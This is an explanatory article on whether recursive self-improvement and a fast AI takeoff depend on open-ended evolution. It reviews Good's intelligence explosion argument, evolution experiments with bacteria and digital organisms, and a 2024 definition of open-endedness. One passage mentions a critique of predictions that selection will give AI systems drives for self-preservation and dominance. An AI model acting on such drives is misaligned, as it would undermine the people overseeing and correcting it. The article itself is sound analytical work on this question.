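# Open-ended evolution, self-improving software and the speed of AI takeoff

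## The claim, its terms and the argument behind it

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which is then better at building the next one. If the loop ran quickly and did not stall, it could produce a fast takeoff, which is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it within months or less. Some people argue from the history of life that the loop will stall. Life on Earth and human culture have kept producing new things for a very long time, whereas search programs eventually stop, and they expect self-improving software to stop too unless it works in the same open-ended way. Critics answer that engineers design, test and copy software in ways that have no counterpart among organisms, which makes evolution a poor guide to how fast AI can improve.

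### Good's argument and the speed of takeoff

The British statistician I. J. Good described the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

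Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the conclusion tacitly relies on repeating the step. A first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. Good's premises establish only the first step. Whether the rest follow depends on how much each new machine improves on its maker. If one machine is 10 percent better than its maker, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, the chain can continue forever without rising more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

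The loop can be an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes, rather than a single program rewriting its own code. On this account, its defining feature is that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A laboratory handing more of its programming to AI is not enough to show that this process is under way. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" even more loosely, including cases where people do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Under either definition, recursive self-improvement can happen without a fast takeoff.

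Writers also put different time scales on "fast". *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves the word for a takeoff within minutes, hours or days and calls one that lasts months or years "moderate". In one of Bostrom's growth models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months. Nearly all of that growth happens in the last ten months, so it is moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by the months-or-less definition. For comparison, Thorstad points out that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

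### Evolution and open-endedness

Evolution is change in a population through variation, selection and inheritance. Suppose birds hunt moths on dark tree bark. Some moths are darker than others, the birds catch more of the pale ones, and offspring resemble their parents, so after some generations most of the moths are dark. Cultural evolution follows the same pattern, except that knowledge and tools spread through learning rather than genes. For example, a potter copies a neighbour's kiln but changes the flue, and apprentices then copy whichever kiln fires best.

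Evolution can also stop. Once the moths match the bark, they change little until the bark changes. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and meaningful things without settling into repetition. Open-ended evolution is evolution with this property, which life on Earth appears to have. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) gives the example of trees and giraffes. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing. Giraffes were a quite different solution, and they could not have evolved without trees because they feed on the leaves. The tree was a stepping stone, which is an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, though it may be useless for the final goal when it appears. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines open-endedness by whether an observer finds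 a system's output both new and learnable.

Open-endedness is not the same as evolution, which Stanley and colleagues regard as only one possible way to achieve it. They think the human brain is probably another. Continuous novelty is not the same as improvement either. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), AI systems that continuously generate diverse and increasingly complex artifacts are already possible, and the next stage of research is to work out how to make their improvements compound.

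### The argument in four steps

No single author supplies the whole case for the requirement. Put together from several, it runs:

1. A fast takeoff needs a long chain of improvements, each opening the way to the next.
2. Search for a fixed goal in a fixed space runs out.
3. The only processes that anyone has seen keep going are biological and cultural evolution.
4. What those two processes share is open-endedness, so self-improving software needs it too.

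Step 1 combines Good's chain with a claim about how far it has to raise machine intelligence. Thorstad, who doubts that a takeoff will happen, agrees that most advocates have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. A short burst of growth would not reach that level, and accelerating growth can level off. World population, for example, grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and demographers now expect it to flatten out at around 11 billion.

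Two separate mechanisms lie behind step 2. One is that searching for a fixed goal discards stepping stones. A program that breeds simulated creatures for walking speed will discard the precursor of a wing, because it does not make its owner walk any faster. Stanley and Lehman responded with novelty search, an algorithm that selects candidates for behaving differently from their predecessors, regardless of performance. They tried it on simulated two-legged robots that could not walk. Novelty search produced robots that, on average, walked significantly better than those bred directly for good walking.

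The other mechanism is exhaustion of the space, which novelty search does not prevent. A maze has only so many places to go, and a robot has only so many interesting ways to walk. Stanley and colleagues expect every program of this kind to stop producing anything interesting within days. Such programs lack a way to generate new problems along with new solutions, as the trees did for the giraffes.

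Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, apply the same thought to current AI. In most of the tasks on which AI does well, people have supplied the concepts, the form of an acceptable answer and the test of success. Changing that frame is a different activity from searching within it, and Cao and Yang define when a new concept does so. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to a task f that a search can find within a set budget, counted as infinite if it finds none, and let L′(f) be the same length once the concept is available. The concept is "generative" for a family of tasks when two conditions hold:

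- the length of the concept itself, plus the sum of L′(f) over the family, is less than the sum of L(f);
- some tasks go from an infinite L(f) to a finite L′(f).

One of their examples of a change of frame is negative numbers, which gave meaning to subtractions that had none. Taken literally, the definition is slightly flawed. If a single task has an infinite L(f), the "before" total is infinite, so any concept that brings the whole family within budget meets the first condition, however long the concept is. The second condition, an exact version of the stepping stone, is the useful one here.

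The evidence for step 3 is that life has kept inventing for several billion years, while evolutionary algorithms mostly run for a couple of days and then converge or get stuck. Recursive, a company founded to build self-improving AI, goes further and declares that Darwinian and cultural evolution "have no ceiling". The record doesn't support so strong a claim, because it consists of only two cases, one of which grew out of the other. Both are also evidence of persistence more than of speed. Life took billions of years to produce its inventions, so a fast takeoff would have to keep inventing as life has, but much faster than life ever did.

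Step 4 is the weakest because "open-endedness" can mean two things. If it means only that new and meaningful things keep coming, step 4 adds almost nothing to step 1, since a long chain of improvements in which each makes the next possible is already such a process. If it means that software must copy evolution's mechanism, with a population, variation, selection and no fixed goal, step 4 makes a substantive claim, but two examples cannot establish it. Stanley and colleagues argue that open-endedness could exist outside nature by remarking that nobody concludes from birds that only birds can fly. The same comparison is an equally good argument against the claim that software must copy evolution's particular mechanism.

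### Three claims of different strength

It is easy to run three claims together here, and the published support for them is very uneven.

Hughes and colleagues write that open-endedness "must be a property" of any superhuman AI, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They reason that individuals and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. Stanley and colleagues were more guarded in 2017, when they wrote that open-endedness "could be a prerequisite to AI, or at least a promising path". The claim by Hughes and colleagues describes the finished system and includes no estimate of how long it will take to arrive.

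A separate claim is that evolution-like methods are the fastest route to such a system, which implies that there are other routes. Recursive comes close to this claim when it calls AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms "the fastest path to superintelligence" and names Darwinian and cultural evolution as the processes that created human intelligence. Hughes and colleagues also write of a fastest path, but theirs is inspired by the scientific method and combines open-ended algorithms with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Evolutionary algorithms are one of four overlapping approaches they sketch, along with reinforcement learning, self-improvement and the automatic generation of tasks.

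The strongest claim, that a fast takeoff cannot happen without open-ended evolution, is mostly an inference from the other two. The nearest thing to it is a challenge in a forum post. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* asks for evidence that deliberate, goal-directed experimentation beats evolutionary discovery by enough, relative to the resources it uses, to make an intelligence explosion possible. The request is fair, but it is weaker than a claim that an explosion is impossible.

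The inference is not valid as it stands. Ordinary goal-directed engineering could produce a superhuman system that is open-ended, and a route that is not the fastest may still be fast. Even the strongest claim, if true, is not by itself a reason to expect slow progress. Hughes and colleagues think that only a few steps may remain before foundation models become open-ended, and anyone who agrees can accept the requirement of open-endedness and still expect a takeoff soon.

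### Which step each critic denies

One way to reject step 1 is to argue that takeoff could come from copying AI systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) considers a future in which individual systems level off near human ability while computing power keeps growing. Millions of copies, each running faster than a person thinks, might together outperform large human organisations without a long series of new designs. The paper leaves open how much research could be divided among the copies.

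Thorstad accepts that the chain must be long but doubts that anything can get through it quickly. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. If AI research follows the same pattern, open-endedness might keep the chain going, but each link would take more research than the last. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI would also make researchers cheap. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They estimate that effective computing power grows roughly tenfold a year, which could let an AI workforce expand 18-fold at constant cost in little more than a year, though its experiments would still take time.

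A critic of step 2 can reply that a fixed frame leaves room for a great deal of discovery. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026 that include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Throughout, the test of success in mathematics remained a valid proof. Cao and Yang observe that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking takes little effort and is formal and automatic. They also mention DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring pieces of its own solutions into new building blocks, as a limited case of a machine enlarging its frame. The critic can accept that a fixed search eventually runs out, because a fast takeoff only requires it to last until AI is far beyond human level, and step 2 doesn't establish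 when it will run out.

The word "only" in step 3 can also be challenged. Genewein and colleagues count division of labour as a mechanism distinct from both genes and culture. They write that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, no matter what books he had.

Critics of step 4 stress that, unlike organisms, AI systems have quick and detailed access to their own code, and a copy can keep everything the original has learned. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can also be more or less Darwinian along a number of dimensions. They are criticizing the prediction that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Takeoff speed is not their subject, but their point is relevant to any argument that a process has the limits of evolution because it evolves.

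### Five questions to ask of any improving process

Flasks of bacteria, chess programs and research laboratories all improve in some sense, and five questions make them comparable.

- What varies? Variation is blind if the changes come without regard to whether they will help, and directed if someone or something chooses them because they are expected to help.
- What selects? The evaluator is whatever scores a new design and so decides whether it survives. Some evaluators are slow, as when a drug candidate needs years of trials. Cao and Yang describe a harder case, in which a new concept proves its worth only on problems that nobody can yet state, so that no existing evaluator can score it.
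- What is kept? A process may hold on to the current best alone, or it may maintain an archive, a stored collection of past designs from which a search can start again.
- Does the improver itself get better? *Hyperagents* gives a case where it did not. Programs became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against themselves, while the learning algorithm that trained them stayed exactly as people had designed it.
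- Where does the process stop, and why there?

In dog breeding, genes vary through mutation and the reshuffling that comes with every mating. This variation is blind, because the breeder picks the parents but cannot choose a particular gene. The breeder also selects among the offspring by a standard such as skill with sheep or the shape of the head, although a puppy must also survive. The living breeding stock preserves the results. Other breeds serve as a rough archive, because a breeder can cross back to them for a lost trait.

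Breeding better sheepdogs does not improve the breeding process. Breeders do get better at their work, but through pedigree records and genetic tests that other people developed. The generation time, or the time for one full turn of the loop, therefore stays at a year or more however good the dogs become. In Good's loop, the product of each turn would take over the work of producing the next.

Breeding for a single trait slows when a closed breed runs short of useful variation, or when the trait starts to harm the animal. English bulldogs have such large heads and narrow hips that vets deliver most of their litters by caesarean. New kinds of dog still appear, usually because people think of a new job for dogs, such as guiding the blind.

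## Bacteria and digital organisms: how long evolution keeps innovating

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument are that search for a fixed goal eventually stops producing innovations and that only biological and cultural evolution keep producing them. Researchers can watch these processes. Bacteria go through tens of thousands of generations within one scientist's career. Digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with errors, can go through a thousand overnight.

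### Twelve populations of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski's experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli* began in 1988 with twelve populations of a single strain, according to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. Every day, researchers move one hundredth of each population into fresh medium with a small amount of glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations. Mutations arise at random, and those that help the bacteria grow in the flask tend to spread.

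Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of the bacteria, which survive freezing, so researchers can later thaw an ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. They define fitness as the descendants' growth rate in this competition divided by the ancestor's, so a fitness of 1.5 means that the descendants grow 50 percent faster.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of such contests. With w for average fitness and t for the number of generations, the curves are:

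- hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)
- power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbolic curve levels off at a relative fitness just above 1.70, while the power law, which fitted the data much better, rises without limit. The power law gives a fitness of 52.5^0.0950, or 1.46, at 10,000 generations and 258.5^0.0950, or 1.70, at 50,000, so the first 10,000 generations added about 0.46 and the next 40,000 only about 0.24. Later on, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about 1.24. The curve reaches twice the ancestor's fitness after some 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers, and three times after about 20 million generations, or roughly 8,500 years.

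Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) checked both curves against later generations in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, using more than 1,100 contests and nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbolic curve predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 percent and the power law 3.9 percent. The bacteria gained 5.1 percent, and all nine populations improved. The power law clearly fits better, and its prediction was, if anything, too low. Still, no finite set of measurements can rule out a much higher ceiling on fitness.

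Two effects slow the gains. A beneficial mutation helps an already fit bacterium less than an unfit one. Lineages with different beneficial mutations also compete, and because the bacteria reproduce without sex, the winners cannot pick up the losers' mutations. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a simple model with just these two effects produces a power law, in which beneficial mutations become less valuable but do not run out.

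Three of the nine populations also evolved much higher mutation rates, and Wiser and colleagues found that such populations gained fitness faster. The process of improvement therefore itself improved, but only by producing more mutations, which were still random with respect to fitness.

Growing faster on glucose improves an ability the ancestor already had. The flasks also contain plenty of citrate, which the ancestor could not use as food under these conditions. After 15 years one population evolved the ability to use it, and its descendants took over and diversified. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that after 30 years none of the other eleven populations had done so. Nobody fully understands why it took so long. Leon and colleagues argue that a population had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided.

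The flask experiment seems hard to reconcile with step 2, because the bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations even though their environment stayed the same and only reproductive success counted. A defender of step 2 can reply that nearly all of the improvement was refinement, and that only one major new way of feeding evolved in twelve populations over 30 years. For a fast takeoff, how the rate of improvement changes matters more than the absence of a limit. The bacteria's improvement doesn't resemble an explosion, since it needs ten times as long for each further gain of 24 percent.

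### Parasites in Tierra

Researchers can read every instruction in a digital organism and replay every run. The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the first systems of digital organisms, a simulated computer named Tierra. Its memory held 60,000 instructions, and Ray started it with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions.

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) explains how the program copied itself. Patterns of do-nothing instructions marked its beginning and end. The program searched for both, subtracted one position from the other to find its length, requested a block of memory of that size and copied itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then received its own processor and did the same. Tierra occasionally flipped bits at random, mostly during copying. Once the memory was about 80 percent full, a routine that Ray named the reaper began deleting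 programs, usually the oldest first, though programs that made errors were deleted sooner. Ray set the programs no goal beyond surviving and copying themselves.

A single error could create a parasite. Flipping one bit turned the pattern that marked the start of the ancestor's copying routine into the pattern that marked the end of the program. A program with this error measured itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lacked the copying routine and could not reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra could run each other's instructions, though not overwrite them, so the offspring found and used a neighbour's copying routine.

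Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions partly got around it. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. The remaining programs were closely related, and some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, which cheats then invaded. Ray had designed none of these relationships, and each made the next possible.

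Long runs of Tierra eventually stop producing anything new, although Ray described its evolution as open-ended. In settings that favoured small programs, self-copying programs shrank overnight from 80 instructions to as few as 22. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierran organisms and found no growth. Everything that evolved was a way of getting copied, and programs could exploit only processor time, memory and other programs.

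### Stepping stones in Avida

Avida, a later platform, rewarded digital organisms for tasks other than copying themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only reproduce. An organism received extra processing time if it read strings of ones and zeros and output the correct result of a logic function.

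The researchers rewarded nine functions. The hardest, EQU (for "equals"), outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms' language had only one logical instruction, and EQU needs at least five uses of it, coordinated with other instructions that move the strings around. Rewards ranged from doubling an organism's processing speed for the two easiest functions to multiplying it by 32 for EQU.

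| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more variants, about 21 million each on average, compared with 12 million for populations with all nine rewards. The middle row covers all 36 ways of dropping one or two of the eight simpler functions, and at least one population succeeded in each case. So the simpler functions were necessary as a group, but no single function or pair was.

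In one population, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU, but it relied on more than two dozen earlier mutations.

Some earlier changes were not useful when they appeared. The mutation just before the last one broke a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful change one step earlier. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded these changes.

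This is good evidence for one of the two mechanisms behind step 2, that search which rewards only the final goal loses the intermediate steps it needs to get there. Fixed goals can still work, since the researchers fixed all nine and nearly half of the populations reached the hardest by way of the others. The researchers anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. The experiment has little bearing on the other mechanism, exhaustion of the space, because it offered no reward beyond EQU.

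### Comparing artificial worlds with fossils

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposed a way to measure whether a world has stopped innovating that works for both programs and fossils. Each kind of organism i has a counter, aᵢ(t), that goes up by one for every time step the kind survives. The diversity, D(t), is the number of kinds alive at time t. Mean activity is the sum of the counters divided by D(t). New activity picks out kinds that have just lasted long enough to suggest they are good at something.

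Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation to estimate how long kinds of organisms would persist by chance. The shadow had the same mutation rate and the same number of births and deaths at the same moments, but chance alone decided which organisms reproduced and which died. Kinds that lasted longer than that in the simulation counted as adaptive.

Bedau and colleagues then sorted evolving systems into three classes. Class 1 systems show no adaptive activity. Class 2 systems keep producing adaptive novelties, but their diversity stays bounded, as when each new one replaces something older. Class 3 systems also keep producing novelties, and their diversity grows without bound. Echo, a simulated world whose agents fight, trade and mate, never got beyond class 2 at any setting they tried. The fossil record was class 3 in both databases they used, one of 7,111 families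 from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. They suspected that no artificial system existing at the time was in class 3.

The comparison between Echo and the fossil record was uneven, because each Echo run took place at a single site, while the fossils come from a whole planet and more than 500 million years. Recent rocks also yield more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the growth of diversity. "Unbounded" here means growing at least in proportion to time, so anything that followed the *E. coli* curve would count as bounded, even though that curve has no ceiling.

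A later world, Alastair Channon's Geb, did pass the test by reaching the highest class, but Stanley and colleagues point out that anyone watching it could see how far it was from nature. Its creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, and little else of interest happened. Researchers still disagree about what the test should be. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports no full consensus on the definition of open-ended evolution. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in their *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, find considerable agreement about its outward signs and less about what produces them.

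### Why artificial worlds level off

Turney (2018) argues in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* that variation, selection and inheritance are enough for a limited kind of evolution but not for a continuous stream of creative solutions. Tierra and Avida, which had all three, fit that view.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions For Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that an open-ended world must meet:

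1. Organisms have to satisfy some minimum requirement before they can reproduce, and the requirement must not be trivial.
2. New organisms create new ways of satisfying it.
3. Organisms themselves decide where and how they interact with the world.
4. Nothing limits, in principle, how large and complex they can become.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) explain in *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open Ended Evolution* that the minimum requirement on Earth is to survive and make a copy of oneself. In Chromaria, a world built by Soros and Stanley, a creature must instead plant itself somewhere with colours similar to its own. At first, creatures can do this only at the world's colourful borders. Each creature that plants itself adds its colours to the landscape, which creates places for creatures that would otherwise have had none. Chromaria stagnated when one of the four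 conditions was not met.

That result is evidence that one of the conditions is necessary in one world. It does not show that the four together are sufficient, and Stanley has since relaxed the third. The conditions explain the results of the older experiments better for Avida than for Tierra. In Avida the list of rewarded functions stayed the same whatever evolved, so it barely met the second condition. In Tierra hosts made parasites possible and parasites made hyper-parasites possible, which seems to meet the second condition, but novelty still declined.

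Jonathan Brant and Stanley turned the second condition into a general method by evolving mazes together with robots that solve them. A maze can reproduce only if at least one robot can solve it, and a robot can reproduce only if it can solve at least one maze. Both populations grew more complex. Stanley and colleagues imagine that a billion-year run might produce mazes the size of the solar system and robots able to solve them, but they leave undecided whether that would be fully open-ended.

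### Experiments from 2026

More recent systems avoid some plateaus but not others. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, removed the scoring of organisms. To survive, a digital organism had to stay within resource limits, and longer genomes took more resources to run. An archive put old genotypes back into the population when novelty fell too low. Evolution stayed active in seven of twelve runs, meaning that at least a tenth of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations, but complexity levelled off in all seven. Sharma then let organisms alter their surroundings by secreting a chemical, and complexity still didn't grow. However, populations of 512 are small, and twelve runs leave a wide margin of error.

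The results in *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) depend heavily on the measure. The organisms are groups of touching cells on a grid. A hash function, a formula that gives any pattern a fixed but effectively arbitrary score, decides contests between them, and the winner copies itself, with errors, over the loser. Since the formula can score patterns of any size, there is always a bigger pattern that might do better.

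On grids up to about 300 cells wide, organisms stayed at two or three cells, while the number of different patterns kept rising throughout 20,000 steps. That rise is weak evidence of innovation, because with the 1,000 cell types of the original model, a row of just three cells can form a billion patterns. On wider grids, up to 400 cells, half or more of the runs at most grid sizes ended with a giant structure that monopolised reproduction, but this growth in size brought no more innovation. The giants won mainly by taking up space, because the model chose contestants by picking cells at random, which gave large structures more chances to copy themselves. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined the opposite edges of the grid, giants appeared in 29 of 30 runs, even on small grids.

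In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues at Google (2026) tried to evolve both copying and problem-solving from 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. The system put two programs side by side in memory, ran them as one and split the result in two again. It had no copy command, so a program spread only if its code happened to write itself over its partner. The world had 32 regions, each with its own polynomial to compute, and programs that answered correctly got more chances to interact.

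Copying emerged and then improved. The first successful copiers used nearly all of their 32 bytes to copy themselves, and the populations solved fewer problems as these copiers spread. Later ones used a compact instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left room for arithmetic. Evolution had improved a mechanism it relies on, and it did so faster when there were problems to solve than when there were none. Even so, when Cicala and colleagues supplied a built-in copy command, the populations solved more of the hard problems than when copying had to evolve.

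Their test of stepping stones went beyond Avida's. Populations that worked on one polynomial in isolation solved at most the 15 simplest of the 32, although each had as many programs as all 32 regions together. Partial credit for numerically close answers made no significant difference, so a program that is nearly right evidently doesn't always contain a part that the right answer needs. Occasional contact between regions did help, with about one interaction in twenty drawing its partner from the whole world. This let code that had solved an easier polynomial spread to a region working on a harder one, but too much contact hurt.

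This system also has a ceiling, which Cicala and colleagues attribute partly to the 32-byte limit and partly to programs having no way to cooperate on a problem. None of the three 2026 systems combines lasting novelty with growth in complexity that resembles life's.

### A missing ingredient or a weak method?

There are two ways to read this record. The first is that artificial worlds lack an ingredient that life has, and that self-improving AI will stall for the same reason until someone supplies it. The evidence for this reading is that worlds of very different design have levelled off, and that more resources have not been enough to prevent it. A larger grid gave Hash Chemistry bigger organisms but didn't stop it levelling off, and Cicala's isolated populations stalled even with 32 times as many programs per problem. Changing how those populations were connected helped far more than adding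 programs.

The second reading is that blind mutation in small worlds is weak, and that we can't conclude anything from this about other methods. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs as long as Avida's ancestor, and each population could test tens of millions at most. Fifty populations rewarded only for EQU never found it. The researchers, however, wrote a program by hand that performs EQU in 19 instructions. They needed no reward for simpler functions, because they knew what EQU was and could work out which steps would produce it. They had learned simpler things first in their own training, but they did not have to evolve them again. Language models that rewrite programs also make directed changes, so failures of blind mutation are weak evidence about them.

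The second reading is more convincing about mutation than about small worlds. With foresight, Avida's populations would have avoided millions of failed variants and learned the nine functions sooner, but they would have had no tenth function to learn. The missing-ingredient reading therefore holds only as a narrower claim about where new problems come from. In AI research, many of them come from outside the software, from users, hardware, mathematics and the failures of earlier systems. The artificial worlds do not show how long such a supply of problems would last, because their designers built in most of what there was to discover.

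## The 2024 paper that calls open-endedness essential for superhuman AI

Whether self-improving AI would stall, as the artificial worlds did, depends partly on what counts as stalling. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a test for open-endedness that applies to any system, living or not. They also argued that an AI must pass this test to be superhuman, and their paper is the clearest statement of that requirement.

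### Novelty and learnability

The definition formalizes a saying of the researcher Lisa Soros, that an open-ended system surprises people "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". One of the paper's examples is a student who reads a rival laboratory's papers in order. The work is novel to the student if still more surprising papers keep coming. It is learnable if reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict. If it is both, the laboratory is open-ended from that student's point of view.

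In symbols, a system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which may be papers, organisms or strategies for a game. An observer who has seen the first t of them predicts a later one, X_T, and ℓ(t, T) is the size of the error. E[ ] stands for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both conditions:

- novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)];
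- learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose an observer who has seen t artifacts predicts the T-th with an average error of 1 − t/T. After 10 artifacts, the error is 0.5 on the 20th, 0.9 on the 100th and 0.99 on the 1,000th. After 50 artifacts, the error on the 100th falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This system meets both conditions, because later artifacts are always harder to predict and seeing more artifacts reduces the error.

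A television that shows random static is not open-ended. Once the observer has learned how often each shade of grey appears, no frame is harder to predict than any other, so there is no novelty. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each switch may bring a surprise, but the channels are unrelated. Watching the old ones doesn't help the observer predict the next, so the system is not learnable.

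The definition doesn't separately require artifacts to be interesting. Observers decide what interests them by choosing which errors count, just as a student might ignore a paper's font but not its method. They must choose before they know anything about the system, because otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent better ones and credit the system with them.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that learnability is a very strict condition, because every extra artifact has to improve every later prediction. A laboratory that published a single misleading paper would fail it. They suggest a looser version in which more experience only rarely makes a prediction worse.

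Two features of the definition limit its use for understanding takeoff. Its variable t counts artifacts rather than hours, so a system that produced one artifact a century could qualify. It also measures surprise rather than ability. In the example above, the error never exceeds 1 however long the sequence runs, much as Ord's chain of ever better machines levels off. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics might "rabbit-hole" into obscure theorems. They consider it an unsolved problem to steer such a system towards a goal without ending its open-endedness. Recursive self-improvement would need that steering, because each product has to be better at AI research, not just new.

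### Three programs that qualified for a time

The paper's first example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its artifacts are the successive strategies it learned in training. They were novel to experts, because AlphaGo won with moves that professionals would seldom play. They were also learnable, because people who studied its play did better against it, although AlphaGo kept finding strategies that beat them.

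A perfect strategy for Go exists, so no program can keep finding better ones forever, and an observer who already knew that strategy would never find AlphaGo novel. Open-endedness also does not guarantee that a system has explored its subject thoroughly. Researchers later found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat re-creations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. AlphaGo's learning algorithm never changed, which shows that a system can be open-ended without recursively improving itself.

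POET, short for "paired open-ended trailblazer", is closer to the coevolving mazes and robots of the last section. It trains a population of agents, each paired with a terrain that changes during training. Small random mutations produce new terrains, and POET looks for challenging ones on which some agents do much better than others. It occasionally moves agents from one terrain to another. Agents eventually crossed terrains that they could not learn to cross by training on them directly, so earlier terrains served as stepping stones. The mutations make POET novel, and their small size makes it learnable, because a terrain's ancestors help predict its features. POET will stop when its agents can cross every terrain that its format can describe.

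AdA is a single large agent that learned to solve tasks in XLand2, a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. Its training favoured the tasks it could learn most from. AdA learned to handle a growing range of tasks it had never practised, some of them at the first attempt, but novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the limited size of the agent's neural network. They call AdA "finitely open-ended", with a time horizon of about a month, and reserve "infinitely open-ended" for a system that would remain open-ended over any period.

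AdA's plateau supports the view that a fixed space eventually runs out of novelty, even if it contains 25 billion tasks and the choice among them is directed. Some plateaus in artificial life were different. A larger grid did not keep Hash Chemistry innovating, but enlarging either the agent or the set of tasks widened the range of worlds AdA could handle. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AdA would need both a richer world and a more capable agent to stay open-ended for longer. They think it would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended if it had been given ten times the computing power without either change.

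### The argument about fixed datasets

Hughes and colleagues use foundation models as their example of a system that is not open-ended. In 2024 developers trained these models mostly on fixed collections of text and images. The paper applies its reasoning about the television to them. Since a model can learn the patterns in such a collection, an observer can in principle learn them too, and after that nothing the model produces will surprise the observer.

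"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" attributes the impression that chatbots never run out of new things to say to the size of the subject matter. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty will keep meeting new ideas for years. Eventually the reader's memory fills up, and more reading no longer makes later articles easier. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. A foundation model can seem open-ended to people for the same reason, even if it isn't open-ended for an observer with a better memory.

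The argument depends heavily on that better observer, someone "who can model their training dataset", which no person can do. Knowing a source also doesn't mean you can foresee everything that follows from it. Go has few rules, and the professionals AlphaGo surprised knew all of them. A model that reasons at length from what it has learned, and checks its conclusions, might likewise keep surprising people long after its training data stopped growing.

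Hughes and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a model could in principle keep recombining ideas within the text it is working on, if something outside the model checks the results. They also accept that developers periodically retrain models on new data, some of it from conversations with users, so the training data is not really fixed.

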